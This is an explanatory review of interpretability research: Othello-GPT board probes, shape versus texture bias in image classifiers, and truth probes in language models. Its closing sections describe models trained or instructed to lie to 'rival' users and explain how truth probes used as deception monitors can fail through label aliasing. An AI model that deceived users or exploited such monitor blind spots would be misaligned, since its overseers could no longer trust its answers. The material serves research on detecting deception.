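The network sometimes appears to find legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves came first in some cases, and this happened more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required the probe to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares needed to make each move legal.

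Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them from simpler clues, such as whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. But it still uses the board code, because when the researchers edited ownership in 1,000 late positions, errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. Late predictions may therefore combine both.

The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network relies on other clues because it fails to compute the full board, or whether those clues make computing the full board unnecessary.

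### When a player has to pass

"Mine" has so far meant a disc that belongs to the player to move. But Nanda and colleagues assigned their labels by move number, so black's discs were "mine" on odd moves and white's on even moves. The two definitions agree until a player has to pass.

Suppose black makes move 49 and white makes move 50. Black then has no legal move, so white also makes move 51. Because 51 is odd, a definition based on move number treats black as the player to move and labels white's discs "yours". But white is actually to move, so those discs are "mine". The two definitions then disagree about every disc until another pass.

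The move lists don't mark passes. Cao and colleagues note that the only sign of a pass is that the same colour moves twice in a row. To detect one, the network has to determine that the other player had no legal move. If "mine" depends only on whether the move number is odd or even, it will refer to the wrong colour after a pass.

None of the studies discussed here tests which definition the network follows after a pass, but several of their results bear on the question.

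- High probe accuracy can't settle it. Cao and colleagues worked out the turn by replaying each game, and their linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.4% accurate. The probe that used the move number reached 99.6%. The two teams tested different games, but the results suggest that the two kinds of label rarely disagree.
- The network usually makes legal predictions after a pass. Garg found that its prediction was legal in 98.67% of such positions, compared with 99.94% overall. Its outputs therefore don't simply break down when the move number gives the wrong player, though errors are much more common. If most passes happen late in the game, the network could make many of these predictions from simpler clues without the correct relative code.
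- Some attention heads alternate between odd and even moves. This could mean that early layers use the move number, with later layers correcting for passes, but the alternation would look the same in games without a pass if the heads followed the player to move.

Cao and colleagues came closest to addressing the question by studying illegal moves. They sampled 1,000 games from the network, and 885 contained no illegal move. They also replaced moves in real games with three types of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and playing where only the opponent had a legal move.

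A linear probe on layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another classified moves as legal or as one of the three types of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about whether a move breaks the rules, though the researchers did not test whether the network uses it. They also measured how far the activations changed from one move to the next. This measure, which required no training on labelled violations, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or 75% with the best sparse autoencoder.

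The third type of violation closely resembles a pass, because in both cases the list contains a move that only the previous player could have made. In a pass, however, the other player had no legal move. Cao and colleagues skipped positions that required a pass when they classified the moves, so their results don't show whether the network distinguishes the two.

A simple, direct test would be to train a probe for "mine" on positions before any pass, then apply it to positions after exactly one pass. The probe's predictions should match the labels from replaying the game if the feature follows the player to move, but should be reversed for nearly every disc if it follows the move number. Even a few dozen positions could distinguish the two, and testing each layer separately would show whether the encoding changes partway through the network. Researchers could then add the "mine" direction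 to the network's activations after a pass and check whose legal moves it predicts.

### Go and chess

Nanda reports that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about relative colours in networks that play Go. Go's two players also place stones under nearly identical rules, so a code for "mine" should be useful for the same reason.

Chess networks also represent the board. In earlier work cited by Li and colleagues, Toshniwal and others found that a chess model seemed to track the pieces, but they did not examine its internal representations. Later studies cited by Cao and colleagues used linear probes and sparse autoencoders to read the board from chess networks, and changed the networks' next moves by editing their representations of the board.

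The case for a relative code is somewhat weaker in chess than in Othello. If every chess piece changed colour but stayed where it was, the legal moves would change, because white and black pawns move in opposite directions. To reuse the same rules for both players, a network would have to turn the board around as well as swap the colours. The covariance argument still applies. If a chess network stores whether a piece is "mine", a linear probe for white and black will miss it when the training positions contain both players' turns equally often.

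Chess players can't pass, so in every legal game from the normal starting position, white moves on odd turns and black on even ones. These games therefore can't show whether "mine" follows the player to move or the move number. The two sometimes differ in Othello, where a player with no legal move has to pass.

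## Texture and shape in image classifiers

In Othello, the pairing between a disc's colour and its owner is reversed in half of all positions. In photographs, an object's shape and texture almost always belong to the same kind of thing, so researchers have had to make artificial pictures to find out whether a classifier follows shape or texture. Much of the later dispute is about what those pictures contain.

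### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Many researchers at the time thought these networks combined edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

They made conflict pictures by style transfer, which adjusts a picture until a separate CNN responds to it in a chosen way. Let Fᵢ(p) be the response of filter i at position p. The new picture should produce nearly the same responses, in the same places, as a picture of a cat. It should also match a picture of elephant skin in the sums

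Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p)Fⱼ(p),

which measure how strongly filters i and j respond together. Because each sum runs over all positions, it preserves which local patterns occur but not where. The result is a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. Given one such picture, the standard network ResNet-50 put a 64% probability on "Indian elephant" and had no cat among its top three answers.

The experiment used 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 everyday categories. For objects such as bottles, the texture was a picture crowded with them. All four networks recognised every source picture. Geirhos and colleagues made five conflict pictures for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category, 1,280 in total. They left out of the count the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

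Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and chose a category, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture. An answer counted as a shape decision if it matched the outline's category and as a texture decision if it matched the texture's. The researchers ignored all other answers, so the shape share is

n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture).

It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

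### Stylized-ImageNet

To test whether a CNN could learn to classify images by shape, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the class. They used a different style-transfer method from the one that made the test pictures, so that the results would not depend on a single method.

BagNets, which use only small patches of an image and can't combine them into larger shapes, were used to check that local patterns were no longer enough to classify the stylised pictures. A BagNet with patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. After training on the stylised pictures, it did so for only 10.0% of them, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50.

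Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the share of ResNet-50's decisions that followed shape rather than texture from 22% to 81%, so the architecture doesn't force a network to rely on texture. However, the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, so some of its shape features may have existed before the retraining.

Accuracy and robustness depended on how the researchers mixed the two data sets. The last column shows corruption error, an average over 15 distortions such as noise, blur and fog, where lower is better.

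| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures made the network more robust, and a final round on ImageNet raised its accuracy slightly above the standard network's. But the network trained only on stylised pictures, which had the 81% shape share, had about the same average corruption error as the standard network. It did better on noise and much worse on blur and changes in brightness. Since it also started from a lower accuracy on clean pictures, the distortions reduced its accuracy by less than these figures suggest. Even so, relying on shape wasn't enough to produce a low error after a distribution shift, and some of the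 gain from joint training may come from the greater variety of pictures.

*Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (Brochu, 2019) applied the same method to four other data sets. On pictures of 101 foods, a network trained normally had the right class among its top five answers for 92.9% of ordinary pictures but only 18.2% of stylised ones. Adding stylised pictures to the training data raised accuracy on stylised pictures to 73.3% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones to 89.7%. The pattern was similar for dog breeds, while accuracy on ordinary pictures of dice, and of cats and dogs, barely changed. Whether texture is merely a proxy depends on the task. Texture and colour probably help to tell one soup from another, so a food classifier that relies on them less loses useful evidence.

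### How much of the picture is texture

Style transfer covers the whole picture with the new texture, while the shape occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) suspected that this imbalance explained much of the preference for texture.

Wolff and Wolff trained networks on drawings in which each class had two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and then tested them on drawings that combined features from different classes. The more pixels a feature covered, the more often the networks classified a drawing by it, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preference reversed. Hermann and colleagues found the same with circles and squares.

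Wolff and Wolff then edited the original conflict pictures and showed them to an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it. The last three columns below follow from the shares and accuracies they report.

| Change to the pictures | Shape share | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| landscape as background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
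| white background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| white background, object half as large | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| white background, object a quarter as large | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Shrinking the object favours shape because halving its width halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter. A white background removes texture and also makes the outline stand out. The landscape background should make the outline stand out less, but the shape share still exceeded half with it.

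An earlier control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues seems to contradict this. They filled silhouettes with texture on a white background, and the networks still classified the images more often by texture than by shape, though by a smaller margin than before. Wolff and Wolff reply that silhouettes lack an object's internal contours, such as the edge of a cat's ear, which style transfer preserves.

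The 22% therefore depends on the particular set of pictures as well as on ResNet-50, and no amount of texture in the pictures is obviously neutral. The table's last row also shows a weakness of the shape share. It rose slightly when the object shrank to a quarter of its size, even though the network gave fewer shape answers.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues add two objections to the one about area. The texture in the conflict pictures still contains colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may reflect those instead. And people in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

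Their more basic objection is that the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict need not be the one it depends on in ordinary pictures. Suppose a network gives each class one point for a matching shape and two for a matching texture, then picks the class with the most points. It will call every cat with elephant skin an elephant, so its shape share is 0%. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" gets three points. If we remove the texture, "cat" still gets one point and every other class gets none. If we remove the shape instead, "cat" gets two. The network is right in both cases, so by a test that removes one cue at a time, it depends on neither.

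Burgert and colleagues ran a test of that second kind on 800 ordinary photographs. They suppressed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also suppressed local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

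| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. They also suppressed two cues at once, and networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only colour. Redundancy between cues can't easily explain that ranking.

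The comparison is uneven, though, because by the paper's own measurements the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 15% to 20% of the edge structure. Removing most of one cue will tend to reduce accuracy more than removing half of another. Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. In a control with an 8 × 8 grid, drawing those lines on unshuffled pictures reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the lines account for only part of the loss.

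The two papers also distinguish texture from shape differently. A "texture" of many bottles consists of small bottle shapes, so a network that relies on it is using texture by the 2018 paper's definition but could equally be using local shape by the 2025 paper's. The papers agree that the basic ResNet-50 can often recognise an object from local patterns without its overall layout. People can too, as they kept 97% of their accuracy after the coarse shuffle.

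Reliance on texture also varies with the data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite images, suppressing texture reduced performance much more than it did in networks trained on everyday photographs. Many classes in satellite images, such as farmland, look like textures from above.

### Testing each cue separately

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept much of the case against the original pictures but object that the suppression test doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still relies on relative scores.

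Eighty-eight people tried to identify the shapes or textures in the conflict pictures and in a new set made for the study. On the original pictures, agreement between people, corrected for chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore reflect textures that people couldn't recognise.

The results also depend on which classes are permitted as answers. When Kim and colleagues considered only a few classes, CNNs trained on ImageNet averaged 20% accuracy for shape and 30% for texture on the conflict pictures. With all of ImageNet's classes available, the averages were 4% and 21%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape share of 40% with a few classes and 16% with all of them.

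In their own data set, each picture isolates one cue. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, such as brain coral, test texture, with 300 pictures each. A picture scores 1/r if the correct class is in place r on the network's ranked list of answers, so second place scores ½. The average scores for the shape pictures and the texture pictures measure the network's sensitivity to each cue.

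The separate scores for shape and texture show changes that a ratio can hide. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues stored a network's numbers with fewer and fewer bits, its shape share on the original conflict pictures rose while its ImageNet accuracy fell. On the new pictures, its sensitivity to both shape and texture fell.

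For ResNet-50, texture made up 0.49 of the total sensitivity, compared with a texture share of 0.77 on the conflict pictures. The sensitivity result is good evidence that the network can use shape when it has no other cue. It is weaker evidence about which cue the network relies on more when both are present, because no picture in that test makes the two compete, and the shape and texture scores come from different categories. If a texture category such as brain coral were harder to recognise for some unrelated reason, the network would look less inclined to use texture.

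### Shape inside networks that answer by texture

Unlike these tests, linear probes examine a network's internal activations. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained such probes on the activations of AlexNet and ResNet-50 in response to conflict pictures. One probe predicted the shape's category and another predicted the texture's. With 16 categories, guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

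| Layer | Shape probe | Texture probe |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, before the final pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% |

AlexNet classifies images by texture more often than by shape, yet probes on its convolutional layers scored higher for shape than for texture. The conflict pictures combine every shape with every texture equally often, so a shape probe can't succeed by using texture as a proxy. However, the pictures come from only ten objects per category, so the probe could have learned to recognise those particular objects unless it was tested on objects absent from its training pictures.

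Shape became harder to decode near the output, with accuracy falling through AlexNet's final fully connected layers and after ResNet-50's pooling step, which averages activations over all positions. The paper suggests that these late stages remove information about shape. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that CNNs learn most of their shape information in the first few passes through the training data and encode it largely in the last few layers. The two results are compatible if shape information builds up through the convolutional layers and then declines just before the output. Islam and colleagues add that a network can encode an object's shape without encoding which object each pixel belongs to.

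A network that decides by texture therefore also represents shape, just as the Waterbirds networks still represented the bird. Probes can't show whether the network uses this shape information, but tests on the edited pictures can. ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 14% of the original conflict pictures and in 44% of the same pictures with a white background. Its weights hadn't changed, so it must already have been able to use shape to classify pictures.

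### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Early studies found that vision transformers classify by shape more than CNNs do. The suppression results suggest that training explains much of this difference, because the vision transformer and the ResNet-50 with modern training have almost the same profile. Design may still matter, since Kim and colleagues found higher shape sensitivity in Swin and CMT, which combine local details into larger structures, than in a plain vision transformer.

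They also tested vision transformers trained on much larger collections of pictures: three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, and several of DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. All of them showed a statistically significant preference for shape on the new pictures, but only one of the three OpenCLIP models did on the original conflict pictures.

A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, often CLIP's, with a language model that processes the encoder's output together with a written prompt. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues showed the original conflict pictures to many such models and asked which of the 16 categories fit best. The models' shape share averaged 61.6%, with most between 53% and 74%, compared with about 60% for CLIP alone. When asked for a short caption instead, the models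 averaged 63.9%. According to the paper, only generative classifiers were known to reach the human level.

In a vision-language model, the language model can change whether the answer follows shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 such models with their image encoders and found that the models' shape shares ranged from 9.5 points below the encoders' to 7.4 points above. In three models whose answer probabilities they could inspect, nearly all the probability went to a single category. For one, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. They conclude that the language model effectively disregards the cue it doesn't follow, but this describes only the answers, and that cue might still be decodable from the language model's activations.

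Prompts also changed the preference. Asking for the texture lowered the shape share, while asking for the shape often made little difference compared with a neutral question. The researchers then had a language model write a series of prompts, telling it the shape share each one produced before it wrote the next. With these prompts, InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape share ranged from 49% to 72%, while the number of pictures it recognised changed little. The researchers searched for the prompts using the test pictures, so the range might be narrower on new pictures.

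The encoder doesn't receive the prompt, so its output for a picture is the same whichever cue the prompt specifies. If the number of recognised pictures stays roughly constant, a 23-point change means the answer switched between shape and texture for at least about 23% of them. For those pictures, the encoder's output must contain both cues in a form the language model can use. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model itself uses either cue depending on the prompt.

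Most answers did not switch, and people are similarly resistant. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, the share of shape answers fell only from 96% to about 70%. Using a larger language model in InternVL-Chat did not make it easier to steer. The chat models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

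## Truth probes in language models and the variables they confuse

Language models sometimes output falsehoods even when they have the information to reject them, so researchers want to read from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. To do this, they train truth probes on the activations for statements labelled true or false. Because it is hard to write true and false sentences that differ only in truth, a probe can score well by following any other variable that usually matches truth.

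### Variables that accompany truth

Two such variables are association (whether the things a statement mentions belong together) and common belief. The table shows where they differ from truth.

| Statement | True | Associated | Widely believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | yes |
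| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | no | yes | yes |

Plausibility, the probability a model assigns to a text, tends to follow associations between words. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured this in Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85. For negated versions it was −0.63, because the model still gave "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". For translations of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95, and −0.89 when the statements were negated.

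When a model answers questions, a truth probe might also be detecting the expected answer instead of the true one, because the two are always the same if the task calls for honest answers.

### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains a small neural network as a probe on statements about several topics, such as animals and cities, and tests it on a topic left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30B and also tested the probes on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy for probes on three late layers. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

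| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 55.5% |
| fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |

Five of the six scores on negations were below chance. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes seem to have followed association only in part. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and the negated company statements to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 52.6% and 60.1%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some correlate of truth.

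A simplified model shows how such a reversal can happen. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Association is then a = tp, a relative encoding of truth with the same form as "mine" in Othello. Suppose the activations are

h = tu + av,

where u and v are the directions for truth and association. A mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark used, takes the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

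- On affirmative statements a = t, so the probe's direction is 2(u + v).
- On negated statements a = −t, so this probe's score is 2(u + v)·(tu − tv) = 2t(|u|² − |v|²). It ranks the statements correctly if |u| is larger than |v|, and backwards if |v| is larger.
- If the training data contain both kinds equally, a averages zero among true statements and among false ones. The probe's direction is then 2u, which works for both kinds when u and v are perpendicular.

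Marks and Tegmark observed patterns that fit this account. In LLaMA-2-13B, activations for true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, the two directions agreed. Within the 13B model, true and false statements about cities separated in the opposite direction from their negations in early layers, but in the same direction in later ones. Smaller models and earlier layers may therefore represent association, while larger models and later layers represent something closer to truth.

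### Plausible text that is not factual

To test for plausibility, Marks and Tegmark made a data set of nonfactual text in which each item ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B. They then trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of ending. These probes were accurate on Spanish translations, where plausible statements are usually true, but did worse than chance on data sets where plausibility and truth conflict.

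By contrast, truth probes transferred well in the 13B and 70B models. Probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. A probe that had learned only which number words go with which comparison couldn't have done this.

Marks and Tegmark also added the probes' directions to the activations at the end of a statement and checked whether the model changed its label. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The direction from logistic regression, a more common kind of linear probe, scored 0.33, although the two probes classified the statements with similar accuracy.

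However, the plausibility direction scored 0.70 by the same measure. This test used affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and plausibility almost coincide, so it can't show which of the two the model was using. Negated translations would have been a better test.

All of their statements were simple and uncontroversial. As they acknowledge, their data can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

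### Newer models and a third category

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that probes fail on negated statements more because of the model than because of the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

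| Models | Topics on which probes did better than chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with their chat or instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

This supports a link with the model's ability, but Bao and colleagues set a low standard by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. A probe at 0.6 would be of little use as a monitor. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights as a control, AUROCs on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes depend on something the model learned in training.

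In the simplified model above, a probe trained only on affirmative statements responds to both truth and association. Whether this reverses its answers on negations depends on how strongly the language model represents each.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested truth probes on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Common probes still transferred poorly between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They also included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labelled "neither". The common probes confidently classified many of these as true or false, even with a procedure that allowed them to abstain. A new probe with three classes, which used every token instead of only the last, did better.

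Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that their probes for "true" and "false" did not point in opposite directions, and they conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposite directions. But adding a third class can produce this result even when truth and falsehood are exact opposites. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" at (0, 1). The probe that separates "true" from the other two classes with the widest margin points along (1, −1), and the one for "false" points along (−1, −1). These directions are perpendicular because both also point away from "neither".

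The third signal may also be a proxy, because a model could detect that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string without representing that the statement lacks a truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further checks.

They also tested whether adding each probe's direction changed the probability of the correct word more than the probability of a random word. An older probe that models truth and negation separately had nearly as large an effect as their own (0.411 against 0.439), although it transferred worse. So a direction can affect the model's output without reliably indicating truth on new topics.

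### How a truth code could arise

Language models learn to predict text whether it is true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that representing truth helps them do this because true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false near false. Annotators marked 2.1% of the events in a set of news articles as certainly false. In 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article, both were marked false, about twice the rate expected if events were independent.

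To test the idea, they trained small transformers on sequences such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A network that detects a wrong first attribute should be less confident about the second. When there are many possible attributes, this knowledge saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

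In a one-layer version, the network learned to compare the attribute it had memorised with the one in its input. Roughly, "France" contributes (Paris − France) to the activations and "Paris" contributes (France − Paris), so a true pair cancels out. "France, Rome" leaves (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome). The network then divides the activations by their length. True pairs have shorter activations, so this enlarges whatever else they contain and makes the next prediction more confident. The division also makes true and false pairs linearly separable, which they were not before.

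When the network learned all of its parameters and 99% of the sequences were true, it memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 batches, but the linear code for truth appeared only after about 7,500. The code never appeared when every sequence was true.

Ravfogel and colleagues found related behaviour in Llama-3-8B. The model assigned the correct last word of a statement about 4.5 times less probability when the statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations tended to raise that probability again. They present their mechanism as one way a truth code could arise and don't expect the same circuit in large models.

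In this theory, "true" means the attribute that usually appears with a subject in the training text. If most of the text repeated a misconception, the network would also encode that misconception as true. The theory therefore explains how a network could represent agreement with its training data, which matches the truth only where the data are mostly right.

### When the true answer is also the expected one

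Some researchers want to use truth probes to monitor models for deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can score below chance on a model trained to deceive for a reason other than the model hiding the truth or no longer representing it.

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial. The table shows the labels for a trial in which L means 0 and K means 1.

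| Label | Definition | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| action | the answer that the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| token | 0 if the prescribed letter comes first in the alphabet, 1 if second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| emitted | the model's actual answer, converted back to a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Now suppose one researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials, and another fits a probe for the prescribed answer.

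1. On every ally trial, truth = action, so the two labels produce the same probe, just as disc and background did in the training pictures. Call its score s.
2. Let s₁ be the score of a random rival trial whose secret bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).
3. On rival trials, action = 1 − truth. Scoring the probe against action therefore swaps the two groups, and its AUROC is P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).
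4. The two AUROCs add up to P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀), which is 1.

Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels in the fitting data "perfect aliasing". Truth and action are always opposite on rival trials, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer scores near 0 for truth instead of near chance.

### Ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B on the game, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. After training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994, because the prescribed answer on those trials was the false one. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials with truth labels scored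 1.000 on the same activations.

The table includes models that Jayabahu trained by reward and one that received only an instruction to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
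| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

The less successful Llama model and Mistral had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so the answer was false about half the time. In both models, the probe fitted on ally trials mostly followed the truth. So although the labels force the two AUROCs to add up to 1, they don't determine which variable the probe follows on rival trials.

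Depth matters too. In the models where the ally-fitted probe ended up reversed, it had scored 1.000 at earlier layers.

The mixed-fitted probe shows that the true bit was still linearly decodable. Truth is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so the probe couldn't have obtained it from a linear combination of those two. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the mixed fit used 700 examples, about twice as many as the ally fit, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes fitted on equal numbers. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

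### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or models often fit a new probe for each. Jayabahu tested this practice on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, using a simpler game without the letter code. Jayabahu fitted a reference probe on ally trials from one version, froze it, and compared it with newly fitted probes on the other 14.

On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On their own, the low refitted scores could suggest that some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. For the version with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were 100% accurate on ally trials.

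Probe scores could differ widely even when the model behaved similarly. Under two of the instructions, the model deceived rivals on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Ally trials don't determine how much a probe relies on truth and how much on the prescribed answer, just as training fixed only the sum of two weights in the small disc network.

A frozen probe may fail on a new task. Jayabahu also fitted probes on both kinds of trial in the original game and applied them to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. In Gemma, the AUROC of these probes fell to 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests only whether the old direction still works, so finding out whether any direction works requires fitting a new probe.

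### Is the recovered bit a belief, and does the model use it?

In the main game, the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe could be reading a stored copy of the prompt. The mixed-fitted probe for Gemma reached 1.000 by layer 4. In another version, the model had to infer the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. The mixed-fitted probe for an instructed Gemma then stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. This delay is evidence that the model computed the bit, at least in that version.

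But the inferred game didn't reproduce the main result. The instructed models deceived rivals only some of the time, and three attempts at training by reward failed to produce a model that told allies the truth and deceived rivals. Nobody has yet shown the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 in a reliably deceptive model that had to work out the truth.

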